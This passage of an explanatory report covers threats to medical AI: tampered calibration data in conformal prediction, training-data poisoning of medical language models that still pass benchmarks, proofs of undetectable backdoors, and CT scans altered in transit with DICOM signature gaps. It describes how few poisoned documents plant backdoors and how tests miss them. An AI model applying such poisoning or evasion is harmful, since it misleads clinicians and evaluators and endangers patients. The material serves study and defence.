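Calibration data also contain accidental errors, which often raise coverage. Clarkson and colleagues assume that each calibration case independently has probability *ε* of coming from another distribution. Coverage on clean new cases is then within *ε* of the target, plus the usual 1/(*n* + 1) on the upper side. With 5% contamination and a 90% target, coverage is between 85% and slightly over 95%.

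Contaminated calibration data can raise or lower coverage, depending on the scores of the contaminated cases. A wrong label usually gets a high score, since a reasonably good model gives it a low probability. High scores raise the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. To measure the effect, Clarkson and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 in which three paid workers labelled each image. They calibrated on 10,000 images, aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment 25 times.

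| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary coverage | Ordinary set size | Adjusted coverage | Adjusted set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference labels | 0% (assumed) | 90.0% | 1.51 | 90.9% | 1.51 |
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
| First worker only | 17.2% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

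The adjusted columns use a correction by Clarkson and colleagues that estimates how much the wrong labels have raised coverage and lowers the threshold to match. The correction works well, but it requires knowing how often workers mistake each class for each of the others. Clarkson and colleagues concede that assuming a known noise level is "not very realistic", and suggest that an upper limit may be available in some applications.

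Developers should lower the threshold to correct for random labelling mistakes, but raise it to correct for an adversary who is trying to reduce coverage. If they mistake tampering for ordinary noise, they may make the loss of coverage worse.

*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) derives the exact worst case for a related problem, where the program predicts a number with an interval around it. As in the previous model, contamination affects cases at random, but the contaminated values can be anything. The paper's formulas imply that, with a 10% error target and 5% contamination, coverage in a large sample can range only from about 89.5% to about 94.7%.

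Yet in the example with 99 scans, altering about 5% of the cases reduced coverage to 85%, because the adversary chose which cases to alter. When contamination is random, only about one in ten of the affected cases originally had a score above the threshold, so lowering the other nine has little effect. An adversary who can read the file would pick the high scores. The worst case in Zhang and colleagues' analysis allows for any contaminating values, but not for deliberate selection of the cases to contaminate.

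The remedies differ by the same amount. When a share *δ* of the data is contaminated at random, an earlier correction by Barber and colleagues sets the error target for calibration to *α*(1 − *δ*), which is 9.5% in this example. Zhang and colleagues proved that no smaller correction works in general. If an adversary selects the cases, the developers would need a target of about 5%.

Once the contaminated share reaches the error target, the worst-case interval can be arbitrarily long, just as ten altered scores out of 99 could make the head-scan program list every type. In simulations with 5,000 calibration cases and a 10% target, the intervals lengthened sharply as contamination approached 10%. On a standard dataset of shellfish measurements, more realistic kinds of contamination mostly did less damage than the worst case.

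### Protection against altered inputs

Much of the research on robust conformal prediction deals with altered inputs at the time of use and generally assumes that the calibration data are clean. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the argument behind nearly all the methods that use smoothing. A clean new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the ordinary prediction set covers it with the guaranteed probability. The robust set is large enough to cover the altered version whenever the ordinary set covers the clean one. If the calibration data are false, this argument fails because a clean new case can no longer be assumed exchangeable with them.

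*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025; ICML 2026) describes a defence in which the defenders deliberately distort their own calibration images, raising the threshold to prepare for distorted inputs. If the inputs are distorted in the same way and to the same degree, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable again. If the degree differs somewhat, coverage moves predictably away from the target. It rises with stronger distortion of the calibration images and falls with stronger distortion of the inputs.

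Qian and Xing tested this on four public image collections with two types of neural network. They distorted the calibration images by up to 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and the test images by a range of amounts around those values. They aimed for 90% coverage and accepted anything between 88% and 92%. Coverage stayed within that band over a range of input distortions. Also training the model on distorted images made the prediction sets considerably smaller. These results assume that the calibration images were authentic before the defenders distorted them, so they don't cover the case where someone had already altered the file.

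*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) makes the same assumption explicitly. The paper proposes a way to establish, with less computation, that no small alteration could change a model's answer. A full robustness certificate based on smoothing needs about 2,000 runs of the model for every image. The paper replaces it with a proxy certificate, which approves an image if the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set by running the full certificate on a few hundred calibration images. The method guarantees that, on average, no more than 5% of future images will be false approvals, meaning images that the check approves although an alteration has changed the model's answer.

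On ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images for alterations of size 0.14. The proxy approved 56.1%, with a measured risk of 2.3%. The proxy's check took one run instead of 1,950, and both methods needed another 50 runs to produce the answer, for totals of 51 and 2,000. The full certificate applies to each image it approves, while the proxy's 5% limit is an average. In one experiment with a larger model, the measured risk was 5.8%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which averages over calibration sets, so the risk for a particular set can exceed 5%.

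The 5% limit holds only if the calibration images come from the same distribution as clean future inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because the images need no labels. An adversary therefore has no labels to falsify, but could still alter or replace the images. The same three researchers showed in 2024 that their cautious threshold for altered calibration data can be combined with protection against altered inputs, provided that the developers set a limit for each type of alteration.

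Some versions of conformal prediction don't assume exchangeability. In online conformal prediction, the program learns after each case whether its set contained the true answer and adjusts the threshold. The long-run error rate then stays on target even if the patients or scanners change. But Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, point out that this guarantee depends on truthful reports about past cases, which noise, communication failures or deliberate manipulation can corrupt. They propose ways to filter the reports or compensate for errors in them. Online methods therefore rely on a continuing stream of authentic reports instead of a calibration file, and the stream may be harder to protect because new reports keep arriving.

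### The limit that somebody has to supply

Developers still need to protect their calibration data, even though coverage can survive some tampering. Each published guarantee holds only up to a limit on the number of altered cases, the size of the alterations, the share of contaminated data or the strength of the distortion. As with the 300 test scans, the developers cannot determine that limit from the data.

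A generous limit on the number of altered cases is safer, but the error target caps that limit. The cap is lowest where safety matters most, because error targets are strictest there. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 1% error target, the ordinary threshold is the 991st smallest score, which leaves room for only nine arbitrary alterations. One laboratory that the FDA investigated had photocopied whole pages of results, so a limit of a few altered cases would have been too low there.

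Limits on the size of an alteration allow more cases to change, but they are hard to choose well. The distances of 0.12 and 0.25 in the 2024 experiments measure the total change across an image. A distortion of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, the smaller of the two that Qian and Xing used for calibration, can total about 1.7 on the same scale for a CIFAR-10 image. In their preliminary trials with this distortion, an earlier smoothing method did not keep its intended coverage. The method's proof covers a different kind of alteration, so this result does not contradict it.

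A usable limit on the number of false labels depends on who handled the data. Suppose 20 technicians each labelled 50 of 1,000 calibration scans, and the developers gave an outside party a hash of the finished file. If the developers are confident that no more than one technician was dishonest, they can assume that at most 50 labels are false. For a 10% error target, they can then use the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st, which makes their prediction sets about as large as those for a 5% target. If two technicians might have been dishonest, the developers would need the 1,001st smallest score, but there are only 1,000 scores, so they lose the guarantee.

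Developers who can collect new data have the simpler option of calibrating on a small set of scans that an independent custodian labels and keeps, as outside contractors did in the IDx-DR trial. Split conformal prediction is valid for small calibration sets. A 10% error target strictly requires only nine cases, and 99 scans support a 90% guarantee without any robust method. Coverage is less precise with the smaller set, typically within about three percentage points of the target for 99 cases, compared with about one point for 1,000 cases that the developers would have to trust without verification.

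## A medical language model that passed its tests after its training data were altered

Conformal guarantees normally survive altered training data, but an ordinary test of the finished model can miss the harm done by false training text, even when nobody has tampered with the test. In January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues reported an example in *Nature Medicine*. They trained large language models, programs that learn to write from huge collections of text, on data containing a little medical misinformation. These models gave more wrong medical answers than models trained on clean text, yet they did about as well on five standard medical tests.

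### False medical text in a public training set

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where nobody checks most of it. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone, the New York hospital system, that this leaves models open to deliberately planted false information. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team worked with The Pile, a public text collection that developers often use for training. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics, spread across about 4.5% of its documents.

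The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material in one of the three fields with misinformation. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about medical subjects the team had not targeted. The team then lowered the share of misinformation to see how little would still have an effect, going down to 0.001% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). TechSpot reported that at that level, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

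Clean models make mistakes too, so the increase in errors matters more than the 7%. Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, put the increase at about 5%, with a P value of 0.038. If this means five percentage points, a clean model would have been wrong in roughly 2% of its answers. If it means a relative rise of 5%, the clean figure would be nearly 7% and the effect would be small. The P value means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. This is fairly weak evidence on its own for an effect at the lowest share of altered data, although the results at higher shares are in the same direction. Carew also noted that the team used only one training dataset.

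This was a laboratory demonstration. NYU Langone's summary names GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 as targets, but according to TechSpot, the false text went into copies of The Pile. The results therefore apply to models trained on those copies and do not show that anyone has altered a commercial product.

### Why the test scores stayed the same

*Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* reports that the five tests included MedQA and PubMedQA, which measure knowledge retrieval and reasoning. Nobody had tampered with the tests. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 such questions correctly, its developers can state with 95% confidence that its accuracy on similar questions is between about 57% and 63%. This is true whatever the model learned about other matters.

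Suppose false training text lowers a model's accuracy on one topic from 60% to 40%, and 1% of the exam questions concern that topic. The overall score then falls from 60% to 59.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop this small at the usual 5% significance level, developers would have to ask the altered model and a clean one about 940,000 questions each. If they asked only about the affected topic, about 95 questions each would be enough. But they would need to know which topic to test, and an adversary who has seen the exam can choose one that it barely covers.

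This can't be the whole explanation, because Alber's altered models also did worse on topics outside the targeted ones. The form of the questions probably matters as well. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports how four general-purpose models responded to questions about unsupported medical claims they had picked up from ordinary, untampered training text. When asked directly whether there was evidence for a claim, the models denied the claim in 85% of responses and supported it in 10%. When the question took the claim for granted, they denied it in only 54% and supported it in 31%, about three times the rate that a test made up of direct questions would have found.

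False information in the prompt has a similar effect. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% on clean medical questions to 38.0% when misleading material was added. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models that repeated false claims placed in realistic hospital notes. Neither study altered training data, but both show that a model's score on a clean exam may reveal little about how it behaves when its input contains false information.

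The closest follow-up to Alber's work is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026). Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and trained matching models on true versions of the same sentences. They then checked directly which capital each model preferred, and used its yes-or-no answers in a guessing game where a fixed rule picked one of eight cities.

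After false training, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of the direct checks, but the game ended on the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. The direct checks also missed some harm. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the right city to the false one. Between two truthfully trained models, only about three games switched this way. A tester who knew which facts to check and found the model right about them could therefore still approve a model that makes worse decisions.

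Tian and Rizoiu also tested one of the models on MMLU, a general exam with 14,042 questions. After training on the false capitals, it scored 4.39 percentage points below its starting level, but only 0.31 points below the version trained on true sentences, a difference well within chance. In a similar experiment with text about the spleen, the score fell 8.0 points, and the versions trained on false and true text differed by only 0.2 points. Most of the loss came from the additional training, so a lower score would not have shown that the text was false.

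A more realistic experiment used Facebook posts that exaggerated the number of arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. A model trained on the posts reported such arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson. The model often repeated the story without the posts' false number, so a test that looked only for the number would have missed those answers.

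### Checking the answers instead of the model

Alber's team tried to repair their altered models with more careful instructions and further training, but neither worked. Letting a model look up documents before answering did not solve the problem either, according to Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025).

They had more success with a separate program that checks each answer against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and flags the answer as possible misinformation if the graph does not contain the relationship stated in the answer. Hackaday reported a test on 1,000 passages. NYU Langone gives the sensitivity as 91.9%, so the check missed about 8% of the harmful content. If 7% of a model's answers are wrong and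 the check catches them at the same rate, about one answer in 175 would be both wrong and unflagged.

The main advantage of the check is that it does not depend on the model's training data, but the graph it uses must be authentic and up to date. If nobody has added a new treatment to the graph, the check can flag a correct statement about that treatment. Still, a hospital can protect and review a curated database much more easily than billions of words from the web.

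Other defences target backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. *SCOUT* (2025) reports tests of one such defence on small models given medical tasks. In three text classifiers, it cut the triggers' success rate from 95–100% to 25–44% and changed accuracy by at most about two points. In seven small chatbots, the rate fell from 31–100% to 0–52%, reaching zero in only one. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, suggest running several different models side by side and having clinicians review cases where the models disagree. The researchers label all their proposed set-ups as unvalidated.

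### The number of altered documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 altered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviours were mostly simple, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and further training on clean text weakened the language switch.

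Abtahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 41 earlier studies, putting the usual number at 100 to 500 altered samples regardless of dataset size. But *Diagnosing our datasets* reports that a model's support for a dubious medical claim depends more closely on the share of documents supporting the claim than on their number. Both findings may be right, because a trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean text does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. A false claim about a well-known drug, however, competes with every accurate document about that drug. Alber's misinformation was of this second kind, so the figure of 250 documents probably doesn't apply to it.

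In all these experiments, the altered text is already in the training set at the start. Text planted on the open web must first be collected and pass through filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text does so, and concluded that such attacks are feasible at web scale.

### Changes that no efficient test can find

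Anyone who asked Alber's altered models enough open-ended medical questions could have seen that something was wrong. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that questioning a model can't always reveal tampering when the adversary is the company that trains it.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company for a program to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the program on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it.

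One of their theorems applies to any classifier and to a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The altered program gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two programs differ, so the difference is infeasible to find if forgery is infeasible. The held-out test gives the same result for both programs, and its limit on the failure rate does not cover applications from someone who has paid the company for help.

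The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot feasibly reverse. Cryptographers generally believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. Rejecting the assumption would be little reassurance, because the digital signatures that protect test records and software updates also depend on it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple types of neural network, no efficient inspection can distinguish an altered network from a clean one, even if the inspector can read all the weights and training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs, so a hash of the training data would not expose the tampering. The proof for one type of network assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions)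 are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. The proof for the other type assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data.

### How far the proofs reach

These theorems show that undetectable changes can exist, but they are not evidence that any system in use contains one. The signature-based proof does not cover an inspector who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from such an inspector. The stronger proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer, whereas modern language models have many. The researchers called this part of their work a proof of concept and left open whether such a change would survive the further training that networks normally receive.

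Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raised another objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the construction based on lattice problems, the change is hidden but the key gives its holder no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than the keyholder's.

Later work has removed some of these limits. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the undetectability proof to modern image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) contains a similar proof for standard image networks, but its method lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice the larger losses.

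Bogdanov and colleagues went further for a restricted class of deep networks, whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m*. They proved that altered and unaltered networks have nearly the same probability distribution, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the distance between the two distributions is *ε* and both kinds of network are equally likely, no test can classify a network correctly with probability above 1/2 + *ε*/2. For *ε* = 5%, that limit is 52.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Apart from logarithmic factors, *ε* shrinks in proportion to √(*m*/*n*). Whoever holds the key to an altered network can make two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do.

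An adversary who can only supply training examples, as in Alber's study, is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The model therefore can't learn a trigger that is too well disguised for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

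But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor will not have them. Kaneko's proof also does not cover adversaries who control the random numbers used in training or who write to the weights directly, including after the model has passed its tests.

### Removing a change without finding it

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues considered several defences meant to work even if inspection cannot find a hidden change. The trainer could prove that the training ran as specified, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and producing it takes much more work than the training. The buyer could train the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can build a network that such training leaves unchanged. The buyer could also add random noise to each input, much as some robust versions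 of conformal prediction do. This works only if the noise is larger than the adversary's changes, and an adversary who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, which they compared to washing one's hands, because it removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They started from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds whole numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. The user doesn't need to know which inputs those are. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over 201 repetitions is wrong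 less than once in 1,000 attempts.

The 2024 paper applies this idea to prediction. Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of a patient's measurements. The method chooses two random points on a straight line through the patient's values, runs the model on those points, and extrapolates to the patient. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, is chosen to look like a typical test case. An adversary gains nothing by corrupting the model's answer for this patient, because the method doesn't use that answer. The random points will also seldom hit other corrupted inputs, since a model that passed an honest accuracy test can't have many. The held-out test could not rule out a backdoor, but it provides one of the two facts needed to neutralise it. The other is that the correct answer is nearly linear.

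The other fact, that correct answers follow a simple pattern, has to come from knowledge of the subject. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results for answers that are close to linear or polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. The basic linear method guarantees an error of at most 20 times the number of measurements multiplied by the model's typical error. With 50 measurements and a typical error of 0.001, it guarantees only that the error is at most 1.

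They described their evidence as preliminary and left open whether broader patterns of this kind are common in real data. Medical advice is a difficult case because a doctor's question about a drug has no obvious equivalent of *x* + *u*, a random question whose answer could be combined with others to answer the doctor's question correctly.

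## CT scans altered between the scanner and the radiologist

A program can be honestly trained and tested and still give wrong answers if someone changes the images it receives. In most hospitals, scans travel over a network from the scanner to a central archive, and from there to the radiologist's screen and any software that reads them. In 2019, researchers in Israel altered lung scans to test the effects of tampering along this route. Both radiologists and screening software diagnosed nonexistent cancers and missed real ones. The international standard for medical images already included tools to guard against such changes, but hospitals seem to rarely use them.

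### The 2019 experiment

A CT scan combines many X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used image-generating AI to alter 70 of 100 lung scans from a public research collection. They added cancers to 35 scans of healthy lungs and removed real cancers from the other 35.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read all 100 scans and spent about 10 minutes on each. For the first 80 scans, they did not know the purpose of the experiment or that some scans had been altered. The researchers then told them about the tampering and asked them to look for it in the last 20. The researchers also tested a program that won a million-dollar lung cancer diagnosis competition in 2017.

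| Scans | Number of scans | Wrong diagnoses, radiologists | Wrong diagnoses, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: genuine, with cancer | 10 | 3% | 0% |
| Blind: genuine, healthy | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Blind: cancer added | 30 | 99% | 100% |
| Blind: cancer removed | 30 | 94% | 100% |
| Informed: cancer added | 5 | 60% | 100% |
| Informed: cancer removed | 5 | 87% | 100% |

For removed cancers, the paper's detailed counts from the blind trial are slightly lower than these figures, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion. In those counts, the radiologists missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%), and the software missed it in 26 of 30 scans.

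After the blind trial, only one radiologist reported anything odd, which was some noise where the researchers had removed a cancer. The radiologists agreed that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed an immediate operation or biopsy.

The warning helped radiologists with added cancers but hardly helped with removed ones. The warned radiologists recognised the tampering in only 2 of 30 judgements of places where a cancer had been removed. They also wrongly suspected a removal in 5 of 23 judgements of untouched places.

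In a separate test, one of the radiologists looked for cancers added by a cruder method and recognised all 10 altered scans, but also labelled 3 of 10 genuine scans as fake. In a hospital where one scan in 10,000 had been altered, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms for every altered scan. Mirsky and colleagues suspected that radiologists who were wrong so often and had little confidence in their answers might choose not to report their suspicions.

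The researchers also tested the network of one working hospital, with its permission, and intercepted and altered CT scans there. The test did not involve misdiagnosing a patient.

### What 100 scans can establish

The study was small, with three radiologists and 70 altered scans, but the blind results were so one-sided that its size matters little for the main finding. If a reader misjudges all 30 scans with an added cancer, the 95% lower limit on the attack's success rate is still about 90%. That limit applies only to similar scans and alterations. The researchers removed cancers between 10 and 16 millimetres across and added cancers that averaged 14.4 millimetres. Results could differ for other organs, other scanners and much larger tumours.

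The informed trial is far less precise because it had only five scans of each kind. The 60% and 87% in the table are 9 and 13 wrong diagnoses out of 15. Even if all 15 readings were independent, which they were not because the three radiologists read the same five scans, the 95% intervals would be about 32% to 84% for added cancers and 60% to 98% for removed ones. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall from 99% to 60%, but it could easily explain the fall from 94% to 87%.

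Mirsky and colleagues argued that using more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three readers agreed closely, scoring 0.84 where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the three were not unusual, but it can't replace testing at other hospitals.

The radiologists were also judging scans from a research collection instead of treating patients. A doctor who sees a fake cancer on a scan will often order a biopsy before operating, and the biopsy would probably find no tumour. Erasing a real cancer from a scan is more dangerous in this respect, because a clear scan gives the doctor no reason to order another test.

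### The effect on a safety guarantee

On the genuine scans in the blind trial, the software found all 10 cancers and cleared all 10 healthy patients. With so few cancers, this result shows only that the software's sensitivity on genuine scans is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. Testing more genuine scans would strengthen that claim but would not extend it to altered ones. When cancers had been removed from the scans, the software found at most 4 of 30.

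A more accurate program would not solve this. If someone has successfully removed a cancer from an image, "no cancer" is the correct reading of that image, and the mistake is assuming that the image still shows the patient accurately.

The hospital might not detect the tampering from its own statistics either. Suppose its radiologists normally find 97% of lung cancers and see 500 patients with the disease each year. If an adversary removes the cancer from one patient's scan, that patient's chance of a correct diagnosis falls from 97% to about 6%, but the hospital's expected sensitivity for the year falls by less than 0.2 percentage points.

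Hospitals often rely on a radiologist to catch the software's mistakes, which works best when the two make different mistakes. In the blind trial, the radiologists missed a genuine cancer in one of 30 readings. Two readers with that miss rate would both miss only about one cancer in 900 if their errors were independent. But their errors are no longer independent when both receive the same false image. Of the 30 patients whose cancers had been removed from the scans, the three radiologists correctly diagnosed 2, 3 and 4. At most nine patients were therefore diagnosed correctly by anyone, and all three radiologists misdiagnosed at least 21.

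A useful second check therefore needs information that did not travel by the same route as the original scan, such as a biopsy or a repeat scan read directly at the scanner.

### Software that looks for altered images

Tampering with scans has become easier since 2019. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report in *MedForge* that image editors that follow written instructions can now realistically add or remove signs of disease. They built a collection of about 90,000 such images, covering 19 conditions, and trained a detector to mark the suspicious area before classifying the image. This may help radiologists, who could then check the area themselves.

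*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested a detector on six types of medical image produced by twelve AI models and reports that it outperformed human experts. This is not a very demanding standard, given how poorly the informed radiologists did in 2019.

A detector may learn the traces left by one image generator and fail on the next. *CTForensics* (2026) provides 75,990 images and ten generators for measuring how well detectors of AI-generated CT images handle unfamiliar sources, but leaves clinical use for later work. *HexMIL* (2026) describes a detector for altered three-dimensional CT scans that was trained on one generator's output and tested on others. It notes that earlier detectors not trained on medical data struggled to detect and locate the changes.

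A detector's accuracy is a statistical claim about fakes like the ones in the test, and an adversary can use a generator that the test didn't include. False alarms are also a problem, because nearly all scans are genuine. Mirsky and colleagues put the number of CT scans in the United States in 2016 at about 79 million. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine scan in 1,000 would raise about 79,000 false alarms a year.

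### Encryption and signatures in DICOM

Mirsky and colleagues concluded that the best way to detect the tampering is for the scanner to digitally sign each scan. Checking the signature works no matter which generator the attacker used, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether the scan looks real.

Nearly all medical scanners and archives exchange images using DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), an international standard that specifies both encrypted connections and digital signatures. A properly set up encrypted connection stops outsiders from reading or changing a scan as it moves between two machines. A digital signature stays with the file, so it can also reveal a change made while the scan is in the archive.

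DICOM (2019) wrote to a German broadcaster, which had asked about exposed image servers, that the standard had included secure connections since 1999. Before then, manufacturers assumed their products would run on a protected network. The current edition, the DICOM Standards Committee's *Security and System Management Profiles* (2026), still has sections on both tools.

DICOM does not require either tool. Its *Security* page says the standard "merely facilitates the use of encryption but does not mandate it", and leaves the choice to manufacturers and hospitals. A hospital can therefore follow the standard without using any of its security features, as *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out.

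In their 2019 study, Mirsky and colleagues asked the company that supplied the tested hospital's image archive why the connections were not encrypted. The company, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, answered that its hospitals did not turn encryption on because "it is not common practice", and that some archives could not support it. Some suppliers offered signatures, but the researchers had never seen an archive that used them.

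In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues found 3,979 DICOM services on the public internet that accepted connections without checking who was connecting (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). None used encryption, and 1,551 had known flaws that an outsider could exploit remotely. They did not try to read or change any patient's records, so the count doesn't show how many services would have accepted an altered scan. They notified the people responsible, but a further check in May showed only a modest improvement. About half of the services had shown no sign of maintenance over five months.

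In October 2025, Brüggemann and colleagues searched for three kinds of exposed healthcare system, including DICOM, and found that 94.4% did not support encrypted connections. These figures can't be applied to hospitals in general, because a system left open to the internet is probably worse managed than most. DICOM estimated in its 2019 letter that the world had about a million devices able to use the standard, so the 3,979 services equal about 0.4% of that number. Nobody seems to have measured how many hospitals encrypt or sign scans on their internal networks, which is where the 2019 test took place.

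### Who is responsible

The DICOM standards body had concluded by 2019 that its standard "did not inherently pose a security risk". It wrote that year that its own job was to define security mechanisms, that manufacturers had to build them into products, and that hospitals had to use them properly. This is a fair description of the division of labour, but it means that no single party can make the whole chain work. A hospital cannot turn on a feature that its scanner lacks, and a manufacturer gains little by adding signatures that no viewer checks.

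Benoît Desjardins, a radiologist, puts more of the blame on manufacturers. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, he said hospitals cannot use most of the standard's security features because manufacturers have not implemented them. He wants scanners to sign images, and receiving systems to check the signatures routinely and warn users when one is missing or cannot be verified. The warning would be useful only once most scanners sign their images, because until then nearly every scan would trigger it. Hospitals keep scanners for many years, so even a quick change in new products would take a long time to reach most patients.

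The manufacturers' association, MITA, has mostly directed its advice at hospitals. According to Health Imaging's *Medical imaging group calls for PACS security checks amid threat*, it encouraged them to read the security documents supplied with their archives and to contact the original manufacturer if they suspect a weakness. The US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3 (2020), more specifically told hospitals to install updates and encrypt the connections between machines in their imaging networks. In 2025 the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published joint security guidelines for radiology departments.

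A change proposal from DICOM (2025) would also update the standard's signature and hash algorithms. *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, is a draft of a related supplement. Better algorithms will keep the signatures reliable, but they don't address the main problem, that few hospitals appear to use signatures.

### The IntelePACS recall

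In November 2026, a flaw in IntelePACS, a widely used archive made by Intelerad Medical Systems, showed why protecting the connections is not enough. The archive stores hospitals' scans and supplies them to radiologists. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reported that the flaw could give an intruder an administrator's powers, including the ability to change or delete studies and lock out legitimate users. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, its middle category, for products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or where the chance of serious harm is remote.

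This kind of recall does not require hospitals to stop using the product. Intelerad told them to restrict access while it prepared software updates. Yesil mentions no misuse of the flaw and no patient whose scans were altered, so the report is evidence of a weakness but not of an attack.

An intruder with administrator privileges could change scans already in the archive even if the hospital encrypted its connections. If the scanner had signed the scans and the radiologist's viewer checked the signatures, the viewer could detect the changes. A deleted study would leave no file to check, so to detect the deletion the hospital would need a separate record of which scans had been made.

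This kind of check is useful even without an adversary, as an earlier fault in the same product shows. According to an FDA recall entry, in 2014 IntelePACS could store an image file with part of its data missing, and the viewing software would then indicate that the file was complete. A hash calculated at the scanner would have exposed the difference.

Other archives and viewers have had comparable weaknesses. GE HealthCare recalled its Centricity Universal Viewer in 2025 and again in 2026. In the first recall, the FDA said that someone could discover login details for service staff and use them to manipulate patient data. In the second, it warned that users' login details might be exposed on a workstation, which could also allow data to be manipulated. Sectra (2025) told hospitals that it had found a critical flaw in its own archive during software development and knew of no case where it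 had been exploited.

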